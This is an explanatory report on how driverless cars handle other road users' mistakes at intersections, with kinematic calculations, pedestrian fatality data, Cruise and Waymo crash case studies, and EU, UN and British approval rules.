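In April 2022, IEEE published standard 2846 to try to settle which assumptions belong in any such model. For each of a set of traffic scenarios, it gives a minimum list of reasonably foreseeable behaviours by other road users. Developers who follow the standard must consider every behaviour on the list. The standard is not tied to a particular model, so a company can satisfy it with RSS or another one. It also describes features that such models share and methods for checking whether a model accounts for the listed behaviours, but these parts are not binding.

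An amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and road users. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft went on sale that month, with the formal version to follow in the summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025. It is a recommended practice, which is weaker than a standard, and gives guidance on three steps:

- finding which scenarios and road users matter in a given operational design domain;
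- deciding which assumptions apply, and updating them as a situation develops;
- justifying the assumptions, including how to arrive at actual values.

The last step matters most because the working group left the values to the developers. Two companies could both follow IEEE 2846 while one assumes that oncoming drivers brake within 0.7 s and the other allows them 2.5 s. At 50 km/h, the second company's vehicles would leave 25 m more space. IEEE also excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard and states that following it does not guarantee safety.

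In May 2026, the working group's voting members were Aurora, Denso, Fortellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attended occasionally as observers. The member companies know the problem best, but they have little reason to agree on strict common values that would slow their own vehicles. A regulator that wants comparable safety cases will have to ask for the numbers and the evidence behind them, because a safety case can cite the standard without including either.

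### Crashes that planning could not have prevented

On 16 November 2026, at about 11:15 a.m., an SUV hit a Waymo car that was stopped at an intersection near 20th Street and Van Buren Street in Phoenix. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported one person with life-threatening injuries and two with lesser ones. According to ABC15's *Three hospitalized after SUV seen colliding with multiple Waymo vehicles in Phoenix* (2026), the SUV hit several Waymo cars, but Waymo told FOX 10 that the SUV hit only one, which was waiting at a traffic light and was pushed into a second in the next lane. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, a register entry that compiles four local reports, adds that the most seriously injured person was the SUV's driver and that one person from a Waymo went to hospital. Police said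 speed may have contributed, but they had no estimate of it and were still investigating.

Other crashes follow a similar pattern. In Los Angeles on 20 December 2024, an SUV ran a red light in an oncoming lane, struck a car, narrowly missed a pedestrian and hit a Waymo waiting at its own red light, according to a crash report held by the California DMV. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 January 2026, a driver ran a red light and hit a car that had the green, pushing both cars into two Waymos, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*. In Scottsdale at 2:53 a.m. one day in June 2026, a fast-moving SUV crossed two lanes and rear-ended a Waymo waiting in a left-turn lane, according to Waymo's report to regulators, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

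Speeding and red-light running are both foreseeable, but foreseeing them would not have helped in these four crashes, because a car waiting at a red light with traffic beside and behind it has nowhere to go. Under RSS the waiting car would not be at fault, and most people would agree. The crashes therefore provide almost no evidence of how well a vehicle's software plans for others' mistakes. In such a crash, the strength of the car and the seat belts protect the passengers, so an operator has reason to insist that passengers wear their seat belts.

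### Red-light runners when the car is moving

Planning for others' mistakes matters more when the driverless car is about to enter the intersection. Shetty and colleagues model a driver who runs a red light at 36 km/h while another car gets a green light. All directions are red for 3 s before that green. The second car's stop line is 16 m before the zone where the two paths cross, and the red-light runner takes 1.7 s to get through that zone.

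A driverless car that crosses the stop line at 40 km/h just as its light turns green reaches the zone 1.4 s later. It can meet anyone who enters the zone 2.7 s or more after their own light turned red. If the driverless car starts from rest at 1.5 m/s², it takes 4.6 s to reach the zone, and only drivers who enter at least 5.9 s into their red are a threat. Shetty and colleagues assume that most violations happen just after the change and that running a light late in the red phase is rare. If so, a car can avoid most red-light runners by approaching a light that is about to turn green slowly enough that it does not cross at speed. This helps less with drunk drivers, who are less likely to run lights only just after the change.

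When its light has been green for a while, the driverless car has to watch the cross street for drivers who run the red light. A driver approaching at 50 km/h who intends to stop with ordinary braking, at 3 m/s², must begin 32 m before the stop line. One who passes that point without slowing will reach the line 2.3 s later. If the driverless car is also doing 50 km/h and has a clear view, it can always avoid a collision. At 20 m or more from the conflict point, it can stop in time with the emergency braking that the EU rules assume. If it is closer, it can drive completely past the conflict point within 1.9 s, before the other driver reaches the line.

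This result has two problems. Many drivers brake late and hard, so software that reacted at 32 m would often brake for people who were about to stop, and the cars behind would not expect it. Waiting for clearer evidence uses up the 2.3 s. The calculation also holds only if the vehicle can see far enough up the side street. A driver doing 90 km/h who brakes at 3 m/s² must start more than 100 m before the line, and few urban corners allow a view that long. The sensible compromise is for the software to ease off early, which has little downside, and to brake hard only when the other driver could no longer stop.

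### The Cruise crash of June 2022

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car began an unprotected left turn on a green light in San Francisco. An oncoming Toyota Prius was in a right-turn lane, travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a 25 mph (40 km/h) zone. According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA that summer, the software predicted that the Toyota would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard and stopped before completing the turn. The Toyota went straight and hit it, and people in both cars had minor injuries.

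The Toyota's driver was speeding and went straight from a turning lane, so an analysis of responsibility would put most of the blame on the driver. Cruise nevertheless recalled the software in 80 cars, which it had already updated in early July. A recall in the United States is a formal acknowledgement that a product has a safety defect. The case shows that an automated driving system can have a defect its maker must repair even when another driver is mostly to blame for the crash.

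Both of the Toyota driver's mistakes were foreseeable. Drivers often speed, and they often go straight from a turning lane after changing their minds or misreading the markings. Cruise's software predicted two things the Toyota might do, but acted on one prediction in a way that was dangerous if the other came true. Under Da's requirement, the car could not have committed to entering the oncoming lane until it had a response that worked for both possibilities or enough evidence to tell which one was happening.

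The Toyota's speed was some evidence of whether it would turn. A driver braking at 3 m/s² needs 48 m to slow from 64 km/h to 20 km/h for a right turn. A driver much closer to the turn than that and still travelling at 64 km/h will probably not turn, whatever the lane markings suggest. Software that gives the lane too much weight assumes that drivers will obey the markings.

### When the oncoming lane is out of sight

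In all these situations the driverless car can see the vehicle that poses the risk. A truck waiting opposite to make its own left turn blocks that view, and mounting the sensor higher does not always help. Shetty and colleagues calculate that a sensor one foot above the roof of an ordinary saloon cannot see over anything taller than about 1.73 m, which includes most pickup trucks.

They ask when such a turn is certain to be safe. The worst case is an oncoming car just beyond what the turning car can see. With their lane widths and vehicle sizes, its driver first sees the turning car from 12 m before the conflict zone. The driver takes ρ seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², so a collision is avoidable only if

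v² ≤ 2 × 4 × (12 − v·ρ)

With a reaction time of 0.7 s, this holds if the oncoming car is travelling at up to 27 km/h (about 17 mph). The limit falls to 20 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 s and to 14 km/h with 2.5 s. Even if the driver reacts in 0.7 s and brakes at 8 m/s², the limit is only 34 km/h. No defensible assumption about human reactions therefore makes the turn provably safe on a 50 km/h street.

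Shetty and colleagues then relax the standard, allowing the driverless car the same crash risk as human drivers at Market and Octavia Streets in San Francisco. This was the city's worst intersection for this type of crash, with ten between 2011 and 2017. They estimate the risk at 1.4 crashes per 100,000 turns. Earlier research suggested that there are about 1,490 near misses for every such crash, so the allowed chance of a near miss is 2.1% per turn. With oncoming traffic at 25 mph (40 km/h), the car can go only if fewer than one car passes every 48 s on average. The car has to judge this by watching the traffic, and to be 99.99% sure, it must see no car pass for 443 s, longer than several signal cycles.

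The 443 s wait depends on that demanding level of certainty. At 95% it would be 144 s, and an operator with traffic records for each hour of the day would hardly need to wait at all. But the records would usually show that the car should not go, because one car every 48 s is 75 an hour, and busy city streets carry many hundreds.

People make this turn every day, mostly without crashing, because they edge out until they can see and because oncoming drivers who notice the nose of the car slow down or move over.

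### Ways around a blocked view

Creeping forward works well because the view improves fastest as the sensor draws level with the truck's side. Suppose the truck's front corner is 10 m ahead of the driverless car's sensor, and oncoming cars drive along a line 2 m beyond the truck's side. If the sensor is s metres short of being level with that side, it can see an oncoming car up to 10 × (s + 2)/s metres away.

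| Sensor's distance from the line of the truck's side | Oncoming lane visible for |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 20 m |
| 1 m | 30 m |
| 0.5 m | 50 m |
| 0.25 m | 90 m |

Creeping also shortens the rest of the turn. From a standstill 1 m before the conflict point, the driverless car needs only 2.8 s to clear it, so the gap that the EU threshold requires at 50 km/h falls from 111 m to 92 m. However, a roof sensor sits behind the front bumper, so the nose may already be in the oncoming lane by the time the sensor can see past the truck. Sensors on the front corners of the car see around the truck sooner. The car should also creep slowly enough to stop within a few decimetres, because otherwise it would still commit to the turn before it could see oncoming traffic.

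While part of the lane is hidden, the fourth RSS principle requires the software to keep assuming that a vehicle is there. The faster that vehicle is assumed to be, the farther the car must see. A car that has crept to within 1 m of the lane needs to see 92 m if hidden drivers keep to 50 km/h, but 147 m if they may be driving at 70 km/h. Assuming that hidden drivers obey the speed limit is not good enough, as the Cruise crash showed. A better choice is a speed that few drivers on that street exceed, which a fleet can measure.

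The software can sometimes rule out the hypothetical car. If the sensors saw 111 m of empty lane just before the truck pulled up, a car doing 50 km/h cannot be closer than 83 m two seconds later. Within a few more seconds it could have covered that distance, so the software must assume the worst case again.

An operator can also avoid the left turn. Shetty and colleagues note that the delivery company UPS plans its routes this way, and a driverless taxi can reach the same street by going around the block or turning at another junction. The detour adds a minute or two to the trip and replaces the risk of the left turn with smaller risks from additional right turns, which have their own crosswalks and cycle lanes. It is probably worthwhile for a turn that is blocked at every rush hour.

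Shetty and colleagues prefer connected sensors. A detector beside the oncoming lane would send a message to the waiting car whenever a vehicle approached. For a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) and a driver who takes 2.5 s to react, they place the detector 56 m from the conflict zone, the driver's stopping distance when braking at 4 m/s². This prevents a collision, but the oncoming driver still has to brake hard. For the driver not to have to brake at all, as in the EU rule, the detector has to cover about twice that distance. A similar system could warn cars that a driver is about to run a red light, which would help at corners where buildings hide the side street.

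The objections to connected sensors are mostly practical. Somebody has to pay for and maintain the equipment, an attacker might falsify its messages, and companies do not want to wait for cities to install it. The San Francisco power cut disrupted traffic lights and mobile networks together, so a car must also be able to drive without the sensor's messages. It should treat silence as "unknown", not "clear", which is only possible if the sensor regularly reports that it is working. Connected sensors are therefore a reasonable addition at a few dangerous intersections, but a whole service should not depend on them.

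A protected signal phase needs no new technology. When the turning car has a green arrow and oncoming traffic has a red light, a truck blocking the car's view matters much less. The main remaining danger is an oncoming driver who runs the red, whom the driverless car would see late because of the truck. Pausing briefly after the arrow appears avoids many of these conflicts. An operator can favour intersections that already have arrows, but only the city can add them. Adding an arrow keeps the oncoming lanes at red for longer, which lengthens queues and makes more drivers brake for a light that used to be green.

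## Pedestrians and cyclists at intersections

A green arrow usually comes with a red signal for people crossing the side street, which keeps them out of the turning car's path if they obey it. Without an arrow, the car has to avoid pedestrians and cyclists on its own.

Pedestrians and cyclists are harder to plan for than drivers. An oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h will be within a 5 m stretch of its lane one second from now, whether its driver brakes hard or accelerates. A pedestrian can stop or turn round within a step, so their position is uncertain by less than 3 m, but that can be the difference between standing on the kerb and being in front of the car. Pedestrians have no indicators or brake lights, and cyclists signal by hand, if at all, and swerve around potholes. A parked van hides an adult completely, and an ordinary parked car can hide a child. In a collision with a vehicle,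 pedestrians and cyclists suffer nearly all of the injury.

### Impact speed and the risk of death

Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality during a vehicle-pedestrian crash*, pooled the results of earlier studies. They put the risk of death at 5% for an impact at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h, with each extra km/h raising the odds by 11%. Rosén and Sander (2009) found much lower risks in German crash investigations and fitted this curve, with v in km/h, in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*:

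P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090·v))

| Impact speed | Hussain and colleagues | Rosén and Sander |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2% | 0.6% |
| 30 km/h | 5% | 1.5% |
| 40 km/h | 12% | 4% |
| 50 km/h | 28% | 8% |
| 60 km/h | 53% | 18% |

Part of the difference probably comes from sampling. Minor collisions are often missing from crash databases, so a study that doesn't correct for this overestimates the number of deaths per collision. In both curves, an impact at 50 km/h is roughly six times as deadly as one at 30 km/h, and designers can rely on that ratio more than on the figures in either column. The risk is higher for older people, and many survivors have severe injuries.

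### What the EU rule requires

The European Commission requires a driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h on urban and rural roads to avoid hitting any pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, and any cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. This applies to every manoeuvre, including turns. If something hid the person from view, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

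Under the regulation's braking values for ordinary passenger vehicles, a driverless car stops in 7.9 m at 30 km/h, 19.5 m at 50 km/h and 27 m at 60 km/h. If a person steps out 12 m ahead of a car doing 30 km/h, a human driver who needs 1.5 s to react hits them at full speed, while the driverless car stops 4 m short. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the Commission assumes braking of 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in but 6 m/s² for a pedestrian, so it evidently accepts that passengers may fall if that prevents harm to someone outside.

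At 30 km/h, the car has to start braking 0.9 s before it would reach the person, and at 50 km/h, 1.4 s before. The table shows how far the person still is from the car's path at that moment.

| Person crossing | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 5 km/h (EU limit) | 1.3 m | 2.0 m |
| Running child at 10 km/h | 2.6 m | 3.9 m |
| Cyclist at 15 km/h (EU limit) | 3.9 m | 5.9 m |
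| E-bike at 25 km/h | 6.6 m | 9.8 m |

A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane passes 0.75 m from the kerb. At 50 km/h it must therefore start braking while the pedestrian is still on the pavement, more than a metre from the edge, when nobody can tell whether they will stop. Braking for everyone who walks towards a kerb would make the car impractical in a city centre. But the passage sets no minimum distance at which the person must appear, so fast brakes alone cannot satisfy it. The car has to slow down in advance near people who might step out, and the regulation elsewhere requires "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians and cyclists.

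A running child exceeds the 5 km/h limit for pedestrians, and an ordinary e-bike exceeds the 15 km/h limit for cyclists. Above these limits, the software may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity, but only if the manufacturer can show that this is safer. The limits apply only to speed across the road, so a cyclist crossing at 45 degrees can ride at 20 km/h and stay within them. Manufacturers must also add scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable situations, and a child running after a ball is clearly one. The limits make more sense as a pass mark for a test than as a description of the people a car will meet.

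The European Commission sets a stricter requirement for car parks. Since March 2026, it has required a car that parks itself, at no more than 30 km/h, to avoid every collision with anyone who crosses its path, at any speed.

### People hidden from view

In the pooled figures, reducing the impact speed from 50 km/h to 30 km/h cuts the risk of death from 28% to 5%. With the EU braking values, a car takes 1.2 s to slow by that much. A pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked van, 1 m from the car's path, reaches the path in 0.7 s, when the car has slowed by only 10 km/h. The car has time to slow to 30 km/h only if it hits the pedestrian with the middle of its front rather than the near corner.

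The requirement is also flawed because it is based on how much speed the car loses, not how fast it hits the person. A car that comes past the van at 50 km/h and hits the person at 30 km/h meets it. A car that had already slowed to 30 km/h and hits the same person at 15 km/h does far less harm but fails, because it has lost only 15 km/h. An approval authority could count the earlier slowing, but the text doesn't require it to.

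The car would have to pass the van at 20 km/h or less to stop in time for that walker, and at 5 km/h or less for a child running at 10 km/h. Driving this slowly past every parked van would be impractical in a city. Moving over helps more than slowing down. With 2 m between the van and the car's path, the safe speed rises to about 50 km/h for the walker and 20 km/h for the child. In the narrow lane of the example street, the car can move over by less than a metre, so it has to slow down near schools and bus stops, and some risk remains.

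### A right turn across a cycle lane

Suppose the driverless car now turns right from the same street. A 2 m wide cycle lane runs along the kerb, and the crosswalk over the side street begins 3 m beyond it. Everyone going straight has a green light, including a cyclist riding at 20 km/h.

The risk a turning car poses to a cyclist starts well before the corner. A car slowing from 50 to 15 km/h at 2 m/s² travels 44 m in 4.9 s, while the cyclist covers 27 m. If the car overtakes the cyclist just as it starts to brake, it reaches the corner only 17 m ahead. The software should therefore decide before braking whether to stay behind the cyclist. California's vehicle code requires drivers to move into the cycle lane before they turn, which leaves the cyclist behind the car instead of beside it.

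At the corner, a car that keeps rolling at 15 km/h needs 1.7 s to get its whole length across the cycle lane. The cyclist, 17 m back, arrives after 3.1 s, so the margin looks acceptable if the car keeps moving. If somebody steps onto the crosswalk, the car has to stop with its rear in the lane behind, as in the left turn, and here it fills the whole cycle lane.

The remedy is again to check the crosswalk first and wait at the near edge of the cycle lane if anyone is about to cross. But a car starting from rest takes 2.7 s to clear the lane. If the EU threshold for crossing traffic also applies to cyclists, the lane must be empty for 29 m behind the car, or 37 m if an e-bike might approach at 25 km/h. The eye-tracking in Toronto showed that human drivers often skip this check. Sensors on the car's flank can monitor the lane every time, but a row of parked cars between the traffic and the cycle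 lane can hide a rider until the last few metres.

The car checks the crosswalk last. People coming from the far corner have to cross half of the side street first, so they are in view for a few seconds. People coming from the near corner walk in the direction the car was going before it turned, so they approach from behind its right side and may be one step from its path. At 15 km/h the car can stop in 2.5 m, and a pedestrian walks only 0.8 m while it brakes. At 25 km/h the stopping distance is 5.8 m, so turning slowly is probably the easiest way to protect pedestrians at this corner.

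### How people on foot judge a car

Pedestrians crossing without a signal judge gaps in traffic much as drivers waiting to turn do, and vehicle size and speed distort their estimates too. If a car might yield, they also watch whether it is slowing, and several experiments suggest that they take slowing itself as a sign that the car will yield.

Braking is not a very clear signal that a car will yield. If people notice slowing only after a change of about 18 km/h, the difference that roadside observers needed to tell two approach speeds apart, they would notice a car braking from 30 km/h at 3 m/s² less than 2 m before it stops. At 1.5 m/s², they would notice nearly 4 m before it stops. People also notice the dip of the bonnet and the sound of the tyres, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but it is still a reason for a driverless car to brake early and gently when yielding.

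In a virtual-reality experiment on gap choice, 48 students each walked across a single lane 120 times, starting half a metre from the kerb. The vehicles travelled at a steady 30 km/h with gaps of 1.4 to 6.4 s between them, and the students knew that the vehicles would never yield. Some were ordinary cars, and the others were automated cars with a roof lamp and a front display that turned red when the car was less than 3.4 s away, yellow up to 4.8 s and green beyond that.

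The students made 12,218 decisions to wait or go. They took long gaps more often in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, and they switched more sharply from waiting to going as the gaps grew. At short gaps their choices hardly differed between the two kinds of vehicle, and they sometimes crossed on red. The results were the same whether automated and human-driven vehicles came mixed or separately.

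Every automated vehicle had the display, so the experiment cannot separate the display's effect from any greater trust in automated vehicles. The vehicles also all moved at one speed, which makes judging gaps easier than on a street. The display's colours suited the participants, whose average age was 19. Crossing the 4 m lane takes 2.9 s at a normal walking pace but 5 s at 0.8 m/s, a plausible pace for a frail person, who would set off on a green display and still be in the lane when the car arrived.

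### Displays and lamps

Most proposed displays for automated vehicles show that the car is going to yield. In *External human-machine interfaces on automated vehicles* (2019), de Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues had 28 people in a virtual street press a button to show when they felt safe to cross. When a car was yielding, they felt safe more of the time if it had a display. In *Eyes on a Car* (2017), Chang, Toda and colleagues gave a car eyes that turned towards the pedestrian, and people decided faster and felt safer. However, Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019) found that displays did not change whether people intended to cross, and Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) concluded that pedestrians mostly rely on their old habits of judging distance and speed.

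The case for signals is strongest when the car is a few metres away and moving at walking pace, where a driver might have waved. A display could replace the wave, save both sides a few seconds of hesitation and compensate for gentle braking, which is hard to see. However, making people feel safer helps only if they are safe. Everyone in view can read a display, including a child the sensors have missed and a cyclist who mistakenly thinks the message is for them. The message also applies only to the car's own lane. If each company invents its own symbols, people will have to learn several sets, and some may learn mainly that the car always gives way and step out in front of it.

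A marker lamp shows only that the automated system is driving, not what the car will do next. The UN is working on such lamps, but its first rules for automated driving, from 2026, do not cover external displays. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle regulation, lists displays among the subjects the drafters have postponed. Final proposals for amendments are due by January 2029 under the plan for the next phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

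Support for marker lamps on automated vehicles has grown, though not mainly for the sake of pedestrians. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025) reports that at a UN meeting on vehicle lighting in October 2025, the chair and the experts from France, Japan and the parts makers' association wanted the lamps to be visible from all sides, to pedestrians as well as police. A draft from June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, made blue-green lamps compulsory at the front and rear and prohibited switching them on by hand. A September proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), justified the lamps on grounds of social acceptance, traffic enforcement and letting emergency vehicles through. It called for a steady light, so the lamp could not be used to signal that the car will yield.

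No regulation exists yet for the turquoise lamps that would show a vehicle is driving itself. At the October 2026 meeting, Japan pressed for a quick finish, while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the colour. Under the current proposals, the lamps would come on only in countries that require them, so a pedestrian who saw an unlit lamp could not be sure that a person was driving.

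### The San Francisco crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless Cruise car waited at a red light in San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then walked onto the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. The Nissan hit her and knocked her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

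Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the crash sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane for the Nissan's | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops there, blocked by oncoming traffic | Still rising |
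| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, a wheel on her legs | 0 |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver caused the first impact, but the Cruise car had several chances to prevent the second. It more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would clear the lane in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had held 22 km/h from the moment she left its lane, it would have been about 13 m away when she came back into it, and braking at the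 EU values would have stopped it in 4.5 m.

According to Koopman, the vehicle would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked immediately, even at 30 km/h. The software took about half a second to respond, and the brakes had slowed the vehicle by less than 1 km/h by the time of impact. Even the weaker braking that the EU rules assume would have cut the impact speed to about 13 km/h if it had started when she entered the lane.

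The robotaxi braked late because its designers had not imagined that two other road users might hit each other. The software tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but it was not built to consider one. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) rightly calls it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane, though Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The woman might equally have seen the Nissan coming and run back the way she came. An automated vehicle should slow down when a person is stuck between lanes of moving traffic, whatever its software can predict.

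A display on the Cruise car inviting her to cross would have been no help against the Nissan.

### Moving after an impact

The software lost track of the woman when the Nissan hit her. It braked hard for the unidentified object in its path because its designers had programmed it to treat such an object as a possible person. After the impact it no longer did so. It misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane, and the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. The car was already moving when remote staff connected. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped after dragging her 6 m only because a wheel was spinning against her body and the software classified this as a fault. The manoeuvre could have continued for 30 m.

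The pull-over was a safety function meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Koopman suspects that Cruise made the car pull over so quickly because the city had complained for months about stalled cars blocking its streets.

The European Commission requires a vehicle to stop after a crash and reach a minimal risk condition. The vehicle may not resume normal operation until its self-checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe state. It is unclear whether these rules would have prevented a Cruise car from dragging a person underneath it. The car was moving to reach a minimal risk condition, not resuming normal operation, and a self-check is of little use when the software no longer tracks the person.

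A better rule, which Koopman also argues for, would keep the car still after any impact that might have involved a person until somebody has looked at the camera images. The stopped car would block a lane, and a driver approaching too fast might hit it from behind. These drawbacks grow if the network fails and no remote assistant can connect. The rule still seems worthwhile on a city street, where it would usually cause only a few minutes of queueing, but a level crossing would be an exception. Remote staff also need to know that calling an ambulance is their job. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called one, and a bystander did so after about two minutes.

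The crash also damaged the evidence regulators rely on. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) made public. In meetings with regulators that day, employees meant to let the video "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the end of it. Cruise's written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. A year later Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). NHTSA had the full video within hours, but anyone counting crashes from the written reports would have recorded a car that stopped after hitting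 a pedestrian.

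## The competent and careful driver as a standard

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. A manufacturer must show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and that the driving system is at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but the rules set no limit on the number of crashes. In *Automated Vehicles*, Britain's Department for Transport (2026) quotes this wording and proposes nearly the same test for British roads.

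### What the UN rules require

The forum approved the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that wins approval in one country can sell the car in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted for an identical text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

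Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members of the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July, six months before that date. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into their own law. China is basing a more detailed national regulation on it. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until the end of July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

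The assessment relies mainly on the safety case, in which the manufacturer divides its general claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support or refute. For the example turn, one small claim might be that the car waits for a long enough gap, and another that it stops short of the oncoming lane if the other driver speeds up. An assessor can then see which evidence supports each claim and which claims have none.

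Manufacturers must supply part of that evidence by testing in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and must show that their simulations are credible. They also need an audited safety management system, which covers company procedures such as who may approve a software release and how a report of a near miss reaches the engineers. After launch, they must monitor the fleet and report on it, and each vehicle must record safety data.

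The co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach is defensible because a company can tune its software to a fixed set of tests. But it leaves approval authorities to judge the quality of an argument, and the text does not always specify how. In September, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum is preparing guidance on applying the rules and may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first applications for approval could arrive before then.

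### Britain's version

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles, which aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that British roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles. A fleet of automated taxis could meet the first aim but not the second if it drew passengers away from buses and so increased total risk.

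Most of the Act is not yet in force. The government consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September 2026 and expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The first parts, which give a legal basis for taxi-like and bus-like services, have taken effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Once the Act is fully in force, a vehicle will need technical approval, where the UN rules apply, and then authorisation under the British test. Ministers will have to assess the fleet's performance every year.

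### Average, attentive or expert

The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from older British law, which defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of such a driver. A court can apply that standard to a particular incident without putting a number on it, but an engineer needs something to measure against.

Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three possible standards:

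- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The fault-based standard would have excused the Cruise car in the June 2022 crash because the other driver was mostly to blame.

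The Department for Transport argues that "careful and competent" is a higher bar than "average", because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is true, but excluding those drivers removes only part of the problem at intersections. Inadequate surveillance was the most common driver error in the crashes Choi analysed, far ahead of distraction, and sober drivers make that error too. The drivers who looked straight at a motorcycle in the simulator and then forgot it would probably have passed a driving test. If they count as careful, the standard allows one of the main causes of intersection crashes, so it makes sense only if "careful" describes a driver who notices what is visible.

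Some people want automated vehicles to be held to the standard of an expert driver. In workshops that the department commissioned, one participant suggested using Britain's advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others liked the idea. Manufacturers responding to an earlier call for evidence said that nobody has defined or measured a standard above careful and competent. When the department asked how a driver above that standard would behave, many of the answers matched those it had received for a careful and competent driver. The most workable interpretation of a competent and careful driver is an attentive driver with ordinary reflexes, although neither the UN nor Britain has settled on it.

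### Three ways to apply the standard

A manufacturer could simulate a model human driver in the same conflict as the vehicle and compare the results, show that the vehicle has every skill on a list, or show that the fleet's rate of deaths or injuries is low enough. UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not presume that any approach is better than the others. It lets manufacturers combine approaches and asks them to explain how they arrived at their interpretation, taking national differences into account.

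Lists of behaviours are the easiest for the public to understand. People in the British workshops mostly described careful driving by what a driver does, and seldom by statistics. BSI's *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications*, a British specification, gives companies and test houses a common vocabulary for such lists. It is hard to know when a list is complete. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed in April 2026 that assessors look at road environments, behaviours, scenario types and traffic rules together, since none is enough alone. A listed behaviour also needs a number before anyone can test it, because "yields to oncoming traffic" could mean leaving a margin of 1 s or the 3.8 s that the EU gap rule requires at 50 km/h.

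An outcome target avoids arguments about individual manoeuvres. The European Commission defines risk as unreasonable when the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than that from a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. It suggests an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. For a taxi averaging 30 km/h, this is one death per 300 million km.

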